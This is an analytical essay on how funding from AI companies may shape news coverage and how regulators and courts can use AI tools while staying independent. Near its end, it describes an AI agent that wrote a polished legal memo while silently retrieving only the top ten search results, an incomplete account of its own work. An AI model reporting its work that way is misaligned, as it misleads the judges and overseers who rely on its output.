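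The complaint has some merit. Tofel worries less about donations from people who made fortunes in AI than about corporate grants, because there will be many such donors with different motives. That is reasonable for journalism as a whole, but Tarbell gets nearly 90% of its money from one source. However, Coefficient Giving is a charity with views about AI risk, and an investor's past stake in Anthropic is a much weaker motive than the company's own profits. Tarbell's money seems more likely to affect which subjects reporters cover than to protect a particular company.

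Other funders also favour particular subjects. The Pulitzer Center, which is giving nine journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate AI's present effects, accuses big technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting stories about extinction (Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*). Even if reporters covered both data centres' electricity use and AI takeover accurately, the balance between the two subjects in the press would still depend partly on who had money to give.

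### How a grant could stop a story

Suppose a nonprofit news site gets $200,000 of its $1 million budget from a programme that OpenAI funds. The grant comes up for renewal in June. In April a source offers the site documents suggesting that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to local teenagers. Checking the documents would take a reporter six weeks and might not produce a story.

OpenAI doesn't call anyone. But the director has been talking for months about the grant's renewal, and the editor knows that two jobs depend on it. She assigns the reporter to one of the other good stories that week. Nothing false appears on the site. If someone later asked the editor whether the grant had affected her decision, she could sincerely say no.

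This account holds only if the site needs the money and its managers believe critical coverage would put that money at risk. Their worry also has to reach the person who chooses stories, and the source has to give up or take the documents to another newsroom with the same funder. News Corp is unlikely to drop an important story to protect 0.6% of its revenue. A small site is more exposed, although a nonprofit that distributes OpenAI's money may decide on renewals without consulting the company.

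Tofel trusts editors because he has often seen them resist funders, but he thinks the temptation to give in grows with the size of the gift. Neither he nor CJR cites a comparison of coverage before and after a deal. The closest measurements concern advertisers, who have paid newspapers for much longer.

### What advertisers' money does to coverage

Beattie, Durante, Knight and Sen (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, examined how American newspapers covered car safety recalls. Recalls are useful for studying advertisers' influence because readers want to know about them and manufacturers would rather they didn't. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Competition with other newspapers for readers reduced this bias, while competition with online platforms for advertisers increased it.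 The second result suggests that publishers give in more easily when they have fewer other sources of income, which is a bad sign for newsrooms now losing their audience to AI summaries.

Established newspapers may resist financial pressure better. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), Reuter and Zitzewitz found that three personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that advertised with them. They found no such pattern in The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal, which had many other advertisers.

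Funding may influence how even a country's leading newspapers cover the funder. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) compared the front pages of Argentina's four main newspapers with the government's spending on advertisements in them from 1998 to 2007. When a paper received more government advertising, it gave less front-page space to government corruption. The advertising may have reduced the coverage, or the government may have rewarded papers that were already friendly.

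These studies make it plausible that AI money influences coverage, but they can't show how much. An advertiser can cancel at short notice, whereas a three-year licensing contract gives the publisher some protection until renewal approaches. Advertising also provided a far larger share of newspapers' income than AI licences do.

### A direct test

Researchers could adapt the recall study to AI companies. They would list events that the companies did not choose to publicise, such as lawsuits, regulators' orders and security failures, and record whether each outlet covered them, how prominently, and whether it did any reporting of its own. They would compare coverage of OpenAI with coverage of similar companies, before and after each outlet signed with OpenAI, and include outlets that never signed.

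If an outlet's coverage of OpenAI's troubles fell after the deal while its coverage of Google's did not, a general loss of interest in AI could not explain the change. A comparison with outlets that had no deals would show whether OpenAI had become less newsworthy. To judge tone, readers would score the articles with the names of the outlet and the company removed.

The selection of outlets would remain a problem, because the publishers that sign with OpenAI may be the ones that already admired it. Comparing coverage around contract renewal dates would help, because long-standing admiration would be a poor explanation for coverage that became gentler in the months before a contract ended and recovered afterwards.

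The study would have to be fairly large. With 20 outlets in each group and 20 events, it could reliably detect a difference between covering 50% of the events and covering 40%, if every decision were independent. But decisions at the same outlet are not independent, and the comparison with other AI companies needs even more data, so 50 outlets in each group would be safer. The study would also miss the documents about teenagers in the earlier example, because researchers cannot count a story that nobody else knows about. Interviews with former staff and with sources whose tips an outlet had turned down might uncover a few such stories.

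### Axios's scoop about Anthropic

On November 25, 2026, Axios published a critical exclusive about Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic that people should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The report relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. It quoted several critics of this view, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures. It also included a reply from Anthropic, which said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

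Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios covered his response the same day. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".

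The first story identified Altman and Ball as OpenAI executives but did not mention OpenAI's payments to Axios alongside their quotations. The follow-up, as first published, did not mention the deal at all. Readers would have wanted to know about it, particularly because Anthropic had gone public the week before and its shares dipped below their IPO-day price that day.

A reporter with no connection to OpenAI would have wanted this story too, so its publication does not show that OpenAI's money bought the coverage. Two weeks earlier, Teslo (2026) had described the same attitude among people who work on AI in San Francisco in *Handing over humanity*. Williams (2026) later argued from public statements, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, that it was reasonable to attribute the view to Anthropic's leaders.

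A single story that Axios would probably have published whether or not OpenAI's money influences it is very weak evidence of that influence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the influence exists, and that Axios would run the story with 90% probability if it does and 80% if it doesn't. Seeing the story should raise her estimate only from 20% to 22%. She would learn much more from finding out whether Axios had ever received an equally good tip about OpenAI and what it did with it.

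### Whether funded journalism is better than none

Publishers usually answer these worries by pointing to the separation between the business side, which makes deals, and the newsroom, which chooses stories. At Axios the separation is incomplete, because VandeHei defends the OpenAI deal as chief executive and also writes about AI companies for the site. In September 2026 he published a piece in which the founder of a European competitor accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety (VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). Publishing it doesn't suggest that he was protecting a funder, though he was also free not to publish it.

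Axios has also reported on allegations that ChatGPT contributed to teenagers' suicides and on OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk, and some of its OpenAI-funded local newsrooms have covered fights over data centres. This coverage rules out a general ban on bad news about OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence against subtler influence. Every competitor was covering the lawsuits, so Axios would have looked strange if it had ignored them, whereas an editor has far more freedom to drop an investigation that no one else has started.

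Defenders of the deals can also argue that losing local reporters does more harm than a conflict of interest. One of the OpenAI-funded reporters, Robert Sanchez, writes two newsletters about a pair of Colorado counties that together are larger than Rhode Island, and he might not be covering them without OpenAI's money. While researching the use of AI in policing, he requested public records with ChatGPT's help, noticed that the agency had left some out, and had the three missing files by the end of the day.

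However, rival outlets already have several reporters in the area that Sanchez covers, and of the first four cities only Huntsville lacks a daily newspaper. Without an OpenAI-funded newsletter, places like these would have less local news, but they would still have some. The argument is much stronger for a town with no reporters at all, where a newspaper that never criticized OpenAI could still scrutinize the sheriff. But if OpenAI funded the only newspaper in each of a hundred such towns, and every editor avoided criticizing the company, those newspapers would provide no check on OpenAI, even if they all scrutinized their local sheriffs.

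## The case that AI strengthens oversight

Defenders of AI tools, like defenders of OpenAI-funded newspapers, argue that imperfect scrutiny is better than none. Independence is valuable because it makes checking possible, but even an independent inspector cannot check a filing without time to open it.

### What refusing the tools would cost

The people and firms that oversight bodies check already use AI. In *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Boughey (2026) writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, report that 30% of financial institutions say they have fully deployed generative AI, compared with 2% of supervisors. More than half of the 148 supervisors surveyed said they lacked the capability to assess AI tools. Supervisors who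 never work with a language model will find it hard to tell when a bank's model is going wrong.

Without AI, regulators would still depend on the institutions they oversee. An examiner with two days to assess a bank's 2,000-page report will read the executive summary, which the bank wrote, perhaps with AI. If she has a model search the rest, she relies more on the model's supplier but less on the bank. That is a good trade for most regulators, because the supplier has no stake in the bank's rating.

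Many oversight bodies don't have enough careful readers, which weakens the comparison critics tend to make between an AI tool and the careful reader it would replace. Court staff in Los Angeles, for example, check each default judgment in minutes and let some invalid ones through. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the EU, and had 2.26 million pending cases at the end of 2024, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. In such places, the alternative to an imperfect tool may be a hurried check, a delay of several years or no review at all.

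### Caputo's proposal

Nick Caputo, a law scholar at Johns Hopkins University, turned this argument into a proposal for American administrative law in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, first posted in February 2026. He starts from the dilemma that governments need experts to regulate complicated industries, but judges, legislators and citizens can't easily follow what the experts do. The dilemma dates from 1887, when Congress created the first modern federal regulator to oversee the railways. While the Supreme Court was considering a technical air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

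Courts responded by checking procedure instead of substance. They ask whether the agency compiled a record, gave reasons and answered objections, so agencies write ever longer documents to survive lawsuits. A recent revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation.

Caputo thinks AI could make such decisions easier to understand. Suppose a rule would cost $400 million now and prevent $1 billion of harm in 30 years. To compare the two sums, analysts apply a fixed annual discount rate, which reduces the value of the benefit for each year of delay. At 3% the benefit is worth about $412 million today and the rule passes. At 4% it is worth about $308 million and the rule fails. An economist could easily spot this, but members of Congress don't have an economist to check every rule. A staff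 member could ask an AI tool which assumptions the conclusion depends on, get page references for them, and see how changing them affects the result.

Caputo expects AI to help most with large numbers of similar decisions, such as disability claims. A correction to a shared model changes every later case, whereas when a court corrects one official's mistake, thousands of other officials carry on as before. AI can help less with technical rules, because it cannot remove scientific uncertainty. When the choice is about values, such as how much privacy to give up for security, he thinks AI should explain the trade-off and leave the decision to people. Otherwise officials could pass off a political choice as a technical result.

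The proposal would make three changes to the law. Agencies would have to add a "Model and System Dossier" to the official record whenever they rely on an AI system to make rules or decide cases. It would describe what the system does, what data it uses, how well it performs, how it fails under deliberate attack, and how much discretion the human reviewer has. It would also record each change to the system, the official responsible for it, and any limits the supplier places on inspection. People challenging a decision could then point to gaps in the dossier.

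If an update significantly changed the outcomes or the reasons behind them, the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. A company with a drug application under review when the FDA switched Elsa from Claude to Gemini could have used such a notice. Whether the rule would have applied depends on how much the FDA's decisions relied on Elsa.

The last change, which Caputo calls "deference to audit", concerns how courts review decisions. Judges would ask whether the agency had tested its AI system thoroughly and had the tests independently verified. If it had, they would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed, but not merely by arguing that AI is untrustworthy.

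Caputo's dossier would give courts something they can check, although an audit's usefulness depends on what it tests, and an accuracy score alone would not reveal shared blind spots. The dossier also depends on agencies filling it in honestly. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) say in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the minimal disclosure standards that the Trump administration set. Courts could at least enforce the dossier.

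He also says his argument holds only if audits become cheaper relative to the complexity of the models they check. If audit costs rise in step with that complexity, he concedes, the dossier will be one more layer of paperwork. No agency has tried it, so nobody can tell yet which will happen.

### Broughel's objection

In August 2026, James Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, answered a shorter essay by Caputo with *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel 2026). He argues that Caputo describes what agencies could produce with AI but leaves out what their officials want. If officials' incentives stay the same, a more capable agency may just produce better-looking justifications. The argument for scrutiny through AI assumes that an agency's published reasons are the ones it acted on.

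Broughel thinks AI could also spoil the information that agencies receive from public comments. Almost all of the 52 federal offices that GAO surveyed said comments had led to some substantive change in their final rules. A detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, which suggested that the sender had something at stake and something to say. Once anyone can generate an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing, officials may discount them all, and people with real knowledge will have less reason to write. Fraud was common even before language models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the repeal of net neutrality rules in 2017 were fake.

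In a reply published with Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks advanced AI might create some of those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agency decisions directly. An agency that expects close scrutiny has more reason to do its work properly. In his longer article, he concedes that AI cannot make legislators oversee an agency if they don't want to.

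The disagreement partly depends on what kind of bad decision an agency makes. Officials might repeal a safety rule to please a donor and write that its costs exceeded its benefits. If the figures don't support that claim, a judge or journalist with a good AI tool is more likely to find the faulty assumption. If the evidence could reasonably support either result, the justification will survive, since the record won't reveal the donor. Caputo's proposal would therefore make unsupported decisions harder to defend, but Broughel is right that it would do little about hidden motives.

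### Faster work, better work and new discoveries

Most of the published gains concern speed. Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, cut the time it takes to check green bond disclosures for misleading claims from four hours to ten minutes, according to Fernández and colleagues. The public benefits if CONSOB uses the saved time to check more bonds, but not if it checks the same number with fewer people. The figure doesn't show whether the faster checks catch as many misleading claims.

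An unnamed central bank told Fernández and colleagues that its AI agent cut the time for a risk review from a week to less than a day and picked out issues that manual checks might miss. If those issues were real, the agent made the review more thorough as well as faster, but there is no count of how many were.

The evidence that AI helps uncover wrongdoing is stronger for audit offices, which check how governments spend public money. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, trained a model to predict corruption in Brazilian municipalities from their budgets. In a simulation, audits targeted using its predictions found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits. Random selection is a fair comparison because Brazil has used a lottery to choose municipalities for audit. But the mayors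 in the data did not know that a model would examine their budgets, so the simulation does not test whether mayors could evade it.

Brazil's auditors also use a tool called Alice, which scans public tenders for signs of fraud or error before the government spends the money. Officials suspended or cancelled bids worth more than 9.7 billion reais after its alerts between 2019 and 2022, according to OECD OPSI's *Robot Alice bid contract and notice analyser*. The comptroller's office counted 1.3 billion of this as a financial benefit, using its own method. There is no estimate of how many of the bids auditors would have stopped anyway. About three quarters of the alerts were unfounded, and auditors spent time on those too. In a pilot, a newer version, Alice 360, raised the number of investigations auditors could complete in three hours from one to four (IDI's *LOTA Talks 2025 ALICE 360 V2.0 AI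 in Procurement Oversight SAI Brazil* (2025)).

For courts, the Pakistani experiment with JudgeGPT provides the best comparison because Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned judges to the chatbot. The experiment covered about half of the country's trial judges, who have no support staff. The 6.3% rise in resolved cases is useful but small beside the backlog. For example, if a district has 10,000 pending cases and receives and resolves 5,000 a year, resolving 6.3% more would reduce the backlog by 315 cases a year. Clearing it would take almost 32 years.

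Much larger claims come from India. BOOM's *Can AI comprehend the complexities of Indian courtrooms* reports that Adalat AI, whose software transcribes hearings in nine states, says it has shortened cases by up to 50%. This is the supplier's own figure, and "up to" makes it hard to interpret. Kerala's High Court requires judicial officers to verify every transcript, which uses up some of the time saved. J-PAL's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity* describes a planned statewide randomised trial that should give a better answer. The trial builds on a pilot in 80 courtrooms and will measure the quality of judgments as well as the number of cases.

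None of these court figures shows that AI found something a judge would have missed. But in the small Los Angeles experiment, law students with an AI assistant caught excessive claims that students without one missed.

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on news organisations, but they have published investigations that depended on AI search. The New York Times used it on several hundred hours of leaked recordings for a 2024 investigation into activists who were preparing to contest the US election. A keyword search would have failed, so reporters would otherwise have had to listen to everything. One reporter needs ten working weeks to listen to 400 hours, so a newspaper could have done this by hand, though perhaps not before the election. The three million pages of the Epstein files would have been too many for a newspaper to read by hand, since at a minute a page they would take one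 person about 25 years.

### Reading 5% of filings or screening them all

A regulator receives 10,000 filings a year, and 400 of them contain a violation. Its staff have time to read 500, or 5%. If they choose at random and spot every violation in what they read, they find about 20 of the 400.

Now the regulator buys a tool that screens all 10,000 filings. The tool misses 30% of the 400 violations, so it flags 280, and it also flags 2% of the 9,600 clean filings, which is 192. Staff can read all 472 flagged filings in the time they have, and they find 280 violations instead of the 20 they would find by reading at random. Screening finds more violations than random reading as long as staff can read everything the tool flags and the tool misses less than 95% of violations.

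False alarms reduce the advantage. If the tool flagged 10% of clean filings, staff would face 1,240 flags, about 77% of them false, which is close to Alice's record. They could read only 500 of these and would find about 113 violations. Even when there are too many flags to read, screening beats random reading if the tool flags filings with violations more often than clean ones. Experienced examiners don't choose at random, but even if their choices were three times as good as chance, they would find only 60 violations without the tool.

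The 120 violations that the tool misses differ from the 380 that random reading misses. If a firm repeats the same violation every year, random reading has a 40% chance of catching it at least once in ten years. But if the tool never flags that kind of violation and staff read only flagged filings, they have no chance of catching it.

Firms can exploit a screening tool once they learn what it misses. But screening would find fewer violations than reading 5% of filings at random only if more than about 93% of violators disguised their filings so well that the tool flagged none of them.

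But the number of violations may change too. It should fall at first, because the chance of being caught has risen from 5% to 70%. Later, some firms that used to obey the rules may see that disguised violations are safe. Suppose 300 of the original 400 violators learn the disguise and 200 new firms join them. The tool now flags 70 of 600 violations. The regulator still finds more than three times as many as it did by hand, but 530 go undetected, up from 380 before it had the tool.

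This would look like success in the agency's own figures, because violations found would have fallen from 280 to 70, as they could if more firms had complied. To tell the difference, staff have to read filings that the tool did not flag. The tool now flags only 258 filings, some of them wrongly, so staff have time to read 242 others. They should find about 13 violations among these, compared with the three or so they would have found in the same number of unflagged filings in the tool's first year. This check works only if some staff can still recognise a violation without the tool.

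The Brazilian lottery has a similar advantage. A mayor can't arrange a budget to avoid a random draw, but might learn to evade a model that looks for particular spending patterns.

### What the capacity argument answers

The capacity argument most weakens the premise that AI use harms oversight by correlating errors, shifting judgment or eroding expertise, because a body can suffer all three and still catch more wrongdoing than before. A regulator that catches 280 violations instead of 20 is a better check on most firms, even if its tool misses some of the same things the firms miss. Staff were never able to read 10,000 filings a year, so AI cannot erode that skill. The argument has little bearing on suppliers' leverage, which Caputo treats as a real danger.

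Proponents of AI in oversight don't dispute that overseers need to be independent, but they add that independence is of little use if overseers can review only 5% of the filings. They accept that overseers increasingly reason with the industry's tools, and recommend that overseers do so more. However, the Brazilian corruption model is an older kind of statistical classifier that needs no foundation model, so agencies can get some of the gains without relying on a large AI company.

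The premise that the loss is hard to notice from inside still holds, since in the screening example the regulator's figures improve as firms learn to evade detection. The premise that the loss is hard to reverse also holds, and the capacity argument supports it, because the more a tool helps a regulator, the more the regulator loses by giving it up. A regulator that gave up the screening tool in its first year would go from finding 280 violations back to finding 20, and its director would have to explain the drop to the legislature.

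## Ways to keep AI-using oversight bodies independent

A regulator that can't do without its AI screening tool can still find out what the tool misses by paying people to look for it. Most safeguards likewise give up some of the time AI saves to keep another way of reaching the answer.

### Working a random sample by hand

The most direct protection against shared errors is to pick some cases at random and have staff handle them without AI and without knowing what the tool concluded. The selection must be random because a tool that helps choose the sample will tend to leave out the files it misjudges.

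Suppose an AI tool has cleared 10,000 files, and 200 of them (2%) contain a violation. If an agency checks by hand 150 cleared files chosen at random, the chance that all of them are clean is about 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 5%. The agency therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missed violation. If it finds none, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% of the cleared files contain one.

Finding one violation doesn't show how many others there are. To estimate the rate to within one percentage point, the agency would need to work about 700 files. If violations were rarer, with only one in every 500 cleared files, it would need to work about 1,400 files for the same 95% chance of finding one.

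Human examiners miss violations too. If they spot only half of those in the files they read, which is a realistic assumption, the agency needs 300 files instead of 150. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits a sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, then adjusts the estimate for what its examiners overlook. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the adjustment nearly doubles the estimated loss from individuals who underreport their tax, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The IRS also had specialists in wealthy taxpayers examine some very high-income returns alongside the usual examiners, and the two groups generally found different problems. Adding a second reader with different training therefore makes the sample a better check.

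Courts already use a similar test in lawsuits. A party that has to hand over documents usually finds them with a search, and the other side may suspect that the search missed some. In an elusion test, someone reviews a random sample of the documents the search left out. A federal court in Illinois ordered the company Deal Genius to run one in 2023 (decision published by FindLaw). The law firm Sidley says the sample typically contains 1,000 to 2,400 documents.

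ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that checking only the documents a search rejected can make the search look better than it was. Two hundred missed documents are about 9% of the relevant total if the search found 2,000 relevant ones, but two-thirds if it found 100. Some of the documents the search selected may also be irrelevant, so reviewers should sample those too. A regulator checking its own AI search tool should likewise sample both the documents the tool selects and those it rejects.

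The cost of a sample depends on the kind of case. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) cite an average of $6,418 for a face-to-face US tax audit and $564 for one conducted by letter, so 150 cases would cost about $963,000 face to face or $85,000 by letter. An agency with a million files would need to sample only about 150, but one with 500 files would need about 130, or about a quarter of its files. Small agencies that use the same tool on similar files could share a sample.

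Such a sample can easily shrink, as the IRS's did, from about 45,000 returns for the 2001 tax year to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. GAO reports that the IRS blames declining resources. The IRS now also uses AI models to help choose the returns. For 2021, it drew 1,500 at random from groups based partly on the models' scores, giving every return some chance of selection. It picked the other 2,500 because the models predicted a large change in the tax owed. The randomly drawn returns can still reveal what the models miss, but the others mostly test whether the models' predictions are correct.

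### Other suppliers and models an agency runs itself

Buying a second model from another company protects an agency against outages and price rises. It protects less against shared errors, because the best models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Comparing tools can still expose some failures. Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin of Stanford report that when researchers asked for a list of all federal crimes, Westlaw's AI survey tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research. It also invented 121. A law clerk with only the Westlaw list might not have noticed how much was missing.

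Some products already combine models from different suppliers. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, a tool that can draft orders and research memos using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CalMatters (2026). Combining models protects against shared errors only if one model checks another's work. If each model does a different part of the job, every part still depends on a single model.

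A public body can also run a model on its own computers, either one it has built or an open-weight model. The body then decides when to change versions, and the developer can't withdraw the model or see what staff ask it. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing a sentencing model trained on internal court data, at a cost of more than $7 million. Ho and Martin doubt that American courts could do the same, since they are short of staff and struggle even to manage documents.

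Ho and Martin also object that a court running its own model would have to use a smaller, open one instead of the most capable commercial ones. They think the gap may be closing and mention Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, says it is US policy to maximise the use of American AI. If the strongest open model is Chinese, an agency could be discouraged from using it.

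A weaker model can be a useful second checker because its errors overlap less with those of the top models. An agency could use a commercial model for the first reading and run an open one itself for the second, if its staff had time to check the extra false alarms. But the open model may miss the same problems as the commercial one, and the firms the agency oversees can download it too.

### Deciding first

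To limit how much staff defer to an AI tool, an agency could make them record a decision before they see its output. An examiner would read the file and enter her conclusion and main reasons. The software would lock the entry and then show her the tool's conclusion. If she changed her mind, she would write down why. Many European breast screening programmes use a related method. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and in some programmes the second doesn't see the first one's opinion.

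Deciding first gives only partial protection, since people in the experiment with faces often switched to a biased AI system's answer even after giving their own. The records may be more valuable as a measurement, because they show how often the tool changed a decision and in which direction, which an inventory of AI uses cannot. If most of an examiner's changes made her findings more lenient, her supervisor would have a reason to recheck those files.

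The main drawback is that the rule takes more time, because the examiner has to read the file herself before using the tool. An agency could therefore reserve it for decisions that depend heavily on judgment, such as whether to approve a drug. The rule also doesn't suit large searches, such as a review of tens of thousands of public comments, because staff can't know in advance what the comments contain. But they could list the arguments they expect and the groups likely to make them, then check whether the AI summary includes them.

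### Keeping skills in use

Regular unaided work is a common remedy for lost skill. In 2013 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, after flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. An inspectorate could similarly have its staff review some files without AI.

In the earlier example, each of the office's 40 examiners completes 30 files a year with AI or 12 without it. If each examiner worked one whole file by hand every year, that file would take about a month, and the office would complete 60 fewer files a year than its usual 1,200, a 5% drop. One day of practice a month would take less time, but an examiner would then need nearly two years to finish a file.

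If the office chose those 40 files at random, the same month of work that kept the examiners in practice would also test the tool, provided the examiners could still recognise violations. The sample would have a 56% chance of including at least one missed violation in the first year, and a chance of more than 90% over three years, if the tool missed a violation in 2% of all files.

New recruits need to do more than one file a year by hand. The office could have them work without the AI tool for their first year, with an experienced examiner marking the results, and give them the tool afterwards. If it hired two people a year, this would reduce its output by about 36 files, or 3%, and by somewhat more if beginners were slower. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial gives some support for this order, since working with AI did not clearly improve the less experienced doctors' unaided skill.

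A manager with a backlog will be tempted to give trainees the AI tool early. A rule that each trainee must complete a fixed number of files without it before promotion would be harder to cut than a general promise of training.

### Versions, logs and exit terms

An agency can reduce a supplier's leverage through its contract. The OMB memo requires agencies to include terms that keep switching costs low, such as portable data and transparent prices. Agencies must also be able to test the system regularly, using data that they choose and the supplier cannot access. OMB encourages, but does not require, agencies to demand that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one fails.

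Files that staff have already worked by hand are good for testing a new version of the model because the agency knows the answers. It can run the same 150 files again and see which results have changed. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier receives the files. The contract then has to bar the supplier from keeping them or training on them, and the agency should not share the answers.

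In March 2026 GSA, which buys software for US agencies, drafted a standard contract clause that would give them time for such tests. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), suppliers would have to keep the old version available alongside the new one for 30 days after a major update and 15 days after a minor one. Fifteen days is plenty of time to rerun old files, but seven examiners would need the whole period to work 150 new files by hand at four hours each.

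In June, GSA (2026) proposed a substantially revised clause and asked for comments before taking further action. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the clause treats both what the government enters and what the model produces as government data. This would help agencies keep their own logs. If a log also records the model version, as Ho and Martin recommend for courts, an agency that discovers a fault can find every decision the faulty version may have influenced.

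Logs also create a risk, because an official's questions to a model reveal unfinished thoughts. Ho and Martin want companies that supply AI to courts to keep no data. The oversight body would therefore have to store its own logs and limit who could read them.

Contractors object to the cost of GSA's clause, and their trade association, PSC (2026), also calls some of the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note that the duties would reach every company in the supply chain, including those that have not signed the main contract. The developer of an open-weight model may have no relationship with the agency using it. The clause is meant to protect agencies from suppliers, but it could make it harder for them to use open-weight models, which give them the most control.

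The US General Services Administration (GSA) has already made concessions to suppliers in its proposed AI contract clause. The revised version exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties and caps the supplier's liability for the cost of ending the service, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The exemption may make it harder for an agency to learn why a model fails, but it would not stop the agency from testing the model's results.

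OMB's memo also leaves a gap by exempting common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. Experiments have shown that suggested text can shift a writer's opinions, so an exempt product could still influence an official's memo.

### What an agency gives up

Even contract terms that secure the return of an agency's data can't restore expertise the agency has lost. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, Karanicolas (2024) advised the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, to take this loss seriously. The report, which gives the author's views and not the Conference's, urges agencies to discuss publicly what they may be giving up as they rely more on AI, including public trust, fair procedure and their own expertise.

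Expertise matters especially because it is a traditional reason for having agencies. Karanicolas cites the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who argue that if contractors' tools do the enforcing, Congress could hire the contractors directly. Karanicolas also warns that AI handles borderline cases poorly, and an official's discretion matters most in those cases.

The report recommends planning a tool's retirement before adopting it and updating the plan for as long as the tool is in use. Otherwise, officials may keep a poor system because they have spent a lot on it or because stopping suddenly would be too disruptive. Karanicolas gives the example of Sigma, a search tool that the US patent office tested but never adopted because it made work more efficient only for examiners with a computer science background. The office could drop Sigma easily because it found the problem before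 its staff depended on the tool.

Karanicolas also recommends judging how strongly a system influences the final decision, not only whether a person reviewed it. Records of reviewers' decisions before and after they see the AI output would help show this influence. Another suggestion is to reassess the system when an appeal succeeds. That would help with tools that are too harsh, but firms don't appeal lenient decisions, so the agency would still need to check a random sample of decisions.

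The advice is based on legal analysis and past failures, not on measurements of lost skill. Many of its examples are older tools that flag suspicious trades or choose sites to inspect, but the argument about expertise applies at least as strongly to tools that write the whole assessment.

### Keeping a company's model out of its own case

An agency could ban the use of a company's model in any investigation of that company. Otherwise the company might see the investigators' questions, and the model's answers might be biased in the company's favour. OMB has no such ban. Its memo exempts an agency's assessment of an AI product when the provider is a target of enforcement, but covers the agency's use of the same product to investigate someone else.

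Ho and Martin argue that contracts should limit a supplier's ability to recognise judges and give them a different product. They cite the precedent of Uber, which identified police and regulators among its users and showed them a simulated version of its app with cars that never arrived. They also worry that an AI company in a lawsuit could adjust its strategy after seeing what the judge had asked its model.

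A ban on using a company's AI models in cases against that company would be easy to write but harder to apply, because the agency would have to know which models run inside every product it uses. In Los Angeles, for example, it would rule out the AI tool Learned Hand in cases against any of the three companies whose models the tool combines. A competitor's model isn't neutral either, since the competitor may gain from a harsh finding. Running an open-weight model on the agency's own computers would usually be safer, as would having staff who can do the work by hand. Few investigations involve AI companies, so the extra cost should be modest for most agencies.

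### A testing environment run by the courts

Judges can't set sensible limits on AI tools if they don't know how the tools fail. In August 2026 Ho and Martin proposed a "playground" in which judges and their staff could try models from several companies. The judiciary would run the interface, control access and keep the records. The models would run in the companies' clouds under contracts negotiated for all the courts together. At first, users could enter only public records. They could put one question to several models, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the answers with ordinary research.

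Courts' contracts with AI companies would forbid training on judges' material, restrict company staff's access to it, and require notice of significant changes to a model. Courts would hold regular meetings for judges and clerks to share useful methods and unexpected failures, so that others could avoid a mistake found in one judge's chambers.

Ho and Martin prefer this to four alternatives. If courts ban AI, litigants will still use it, and judges will be less able to spot its mistakes. If judges use personal accounts, an AI company's consumer terms may govern what happens to their unfinished reasoning. If judges use only Westlaw and LexisNexis, they will be relying on tools that Ho and Martin found weaker on several legal tasks. A model built by the courts would be expensive and probably less capable.

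One of Ho and Martin's demonstrations shows why an AI agent's intermediate steps matter. They asked an agent to assess whether a federal agency had properly answered objections to its repeal of environmental rules. In 18 minutes the agent downloaded more than 500,000 words from the 88,800 comments in the public file and wrote a well-organised memo with precise citations. But when Ho and Martin checked its work, they found that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search, which a judge could not have known from the memo alone.

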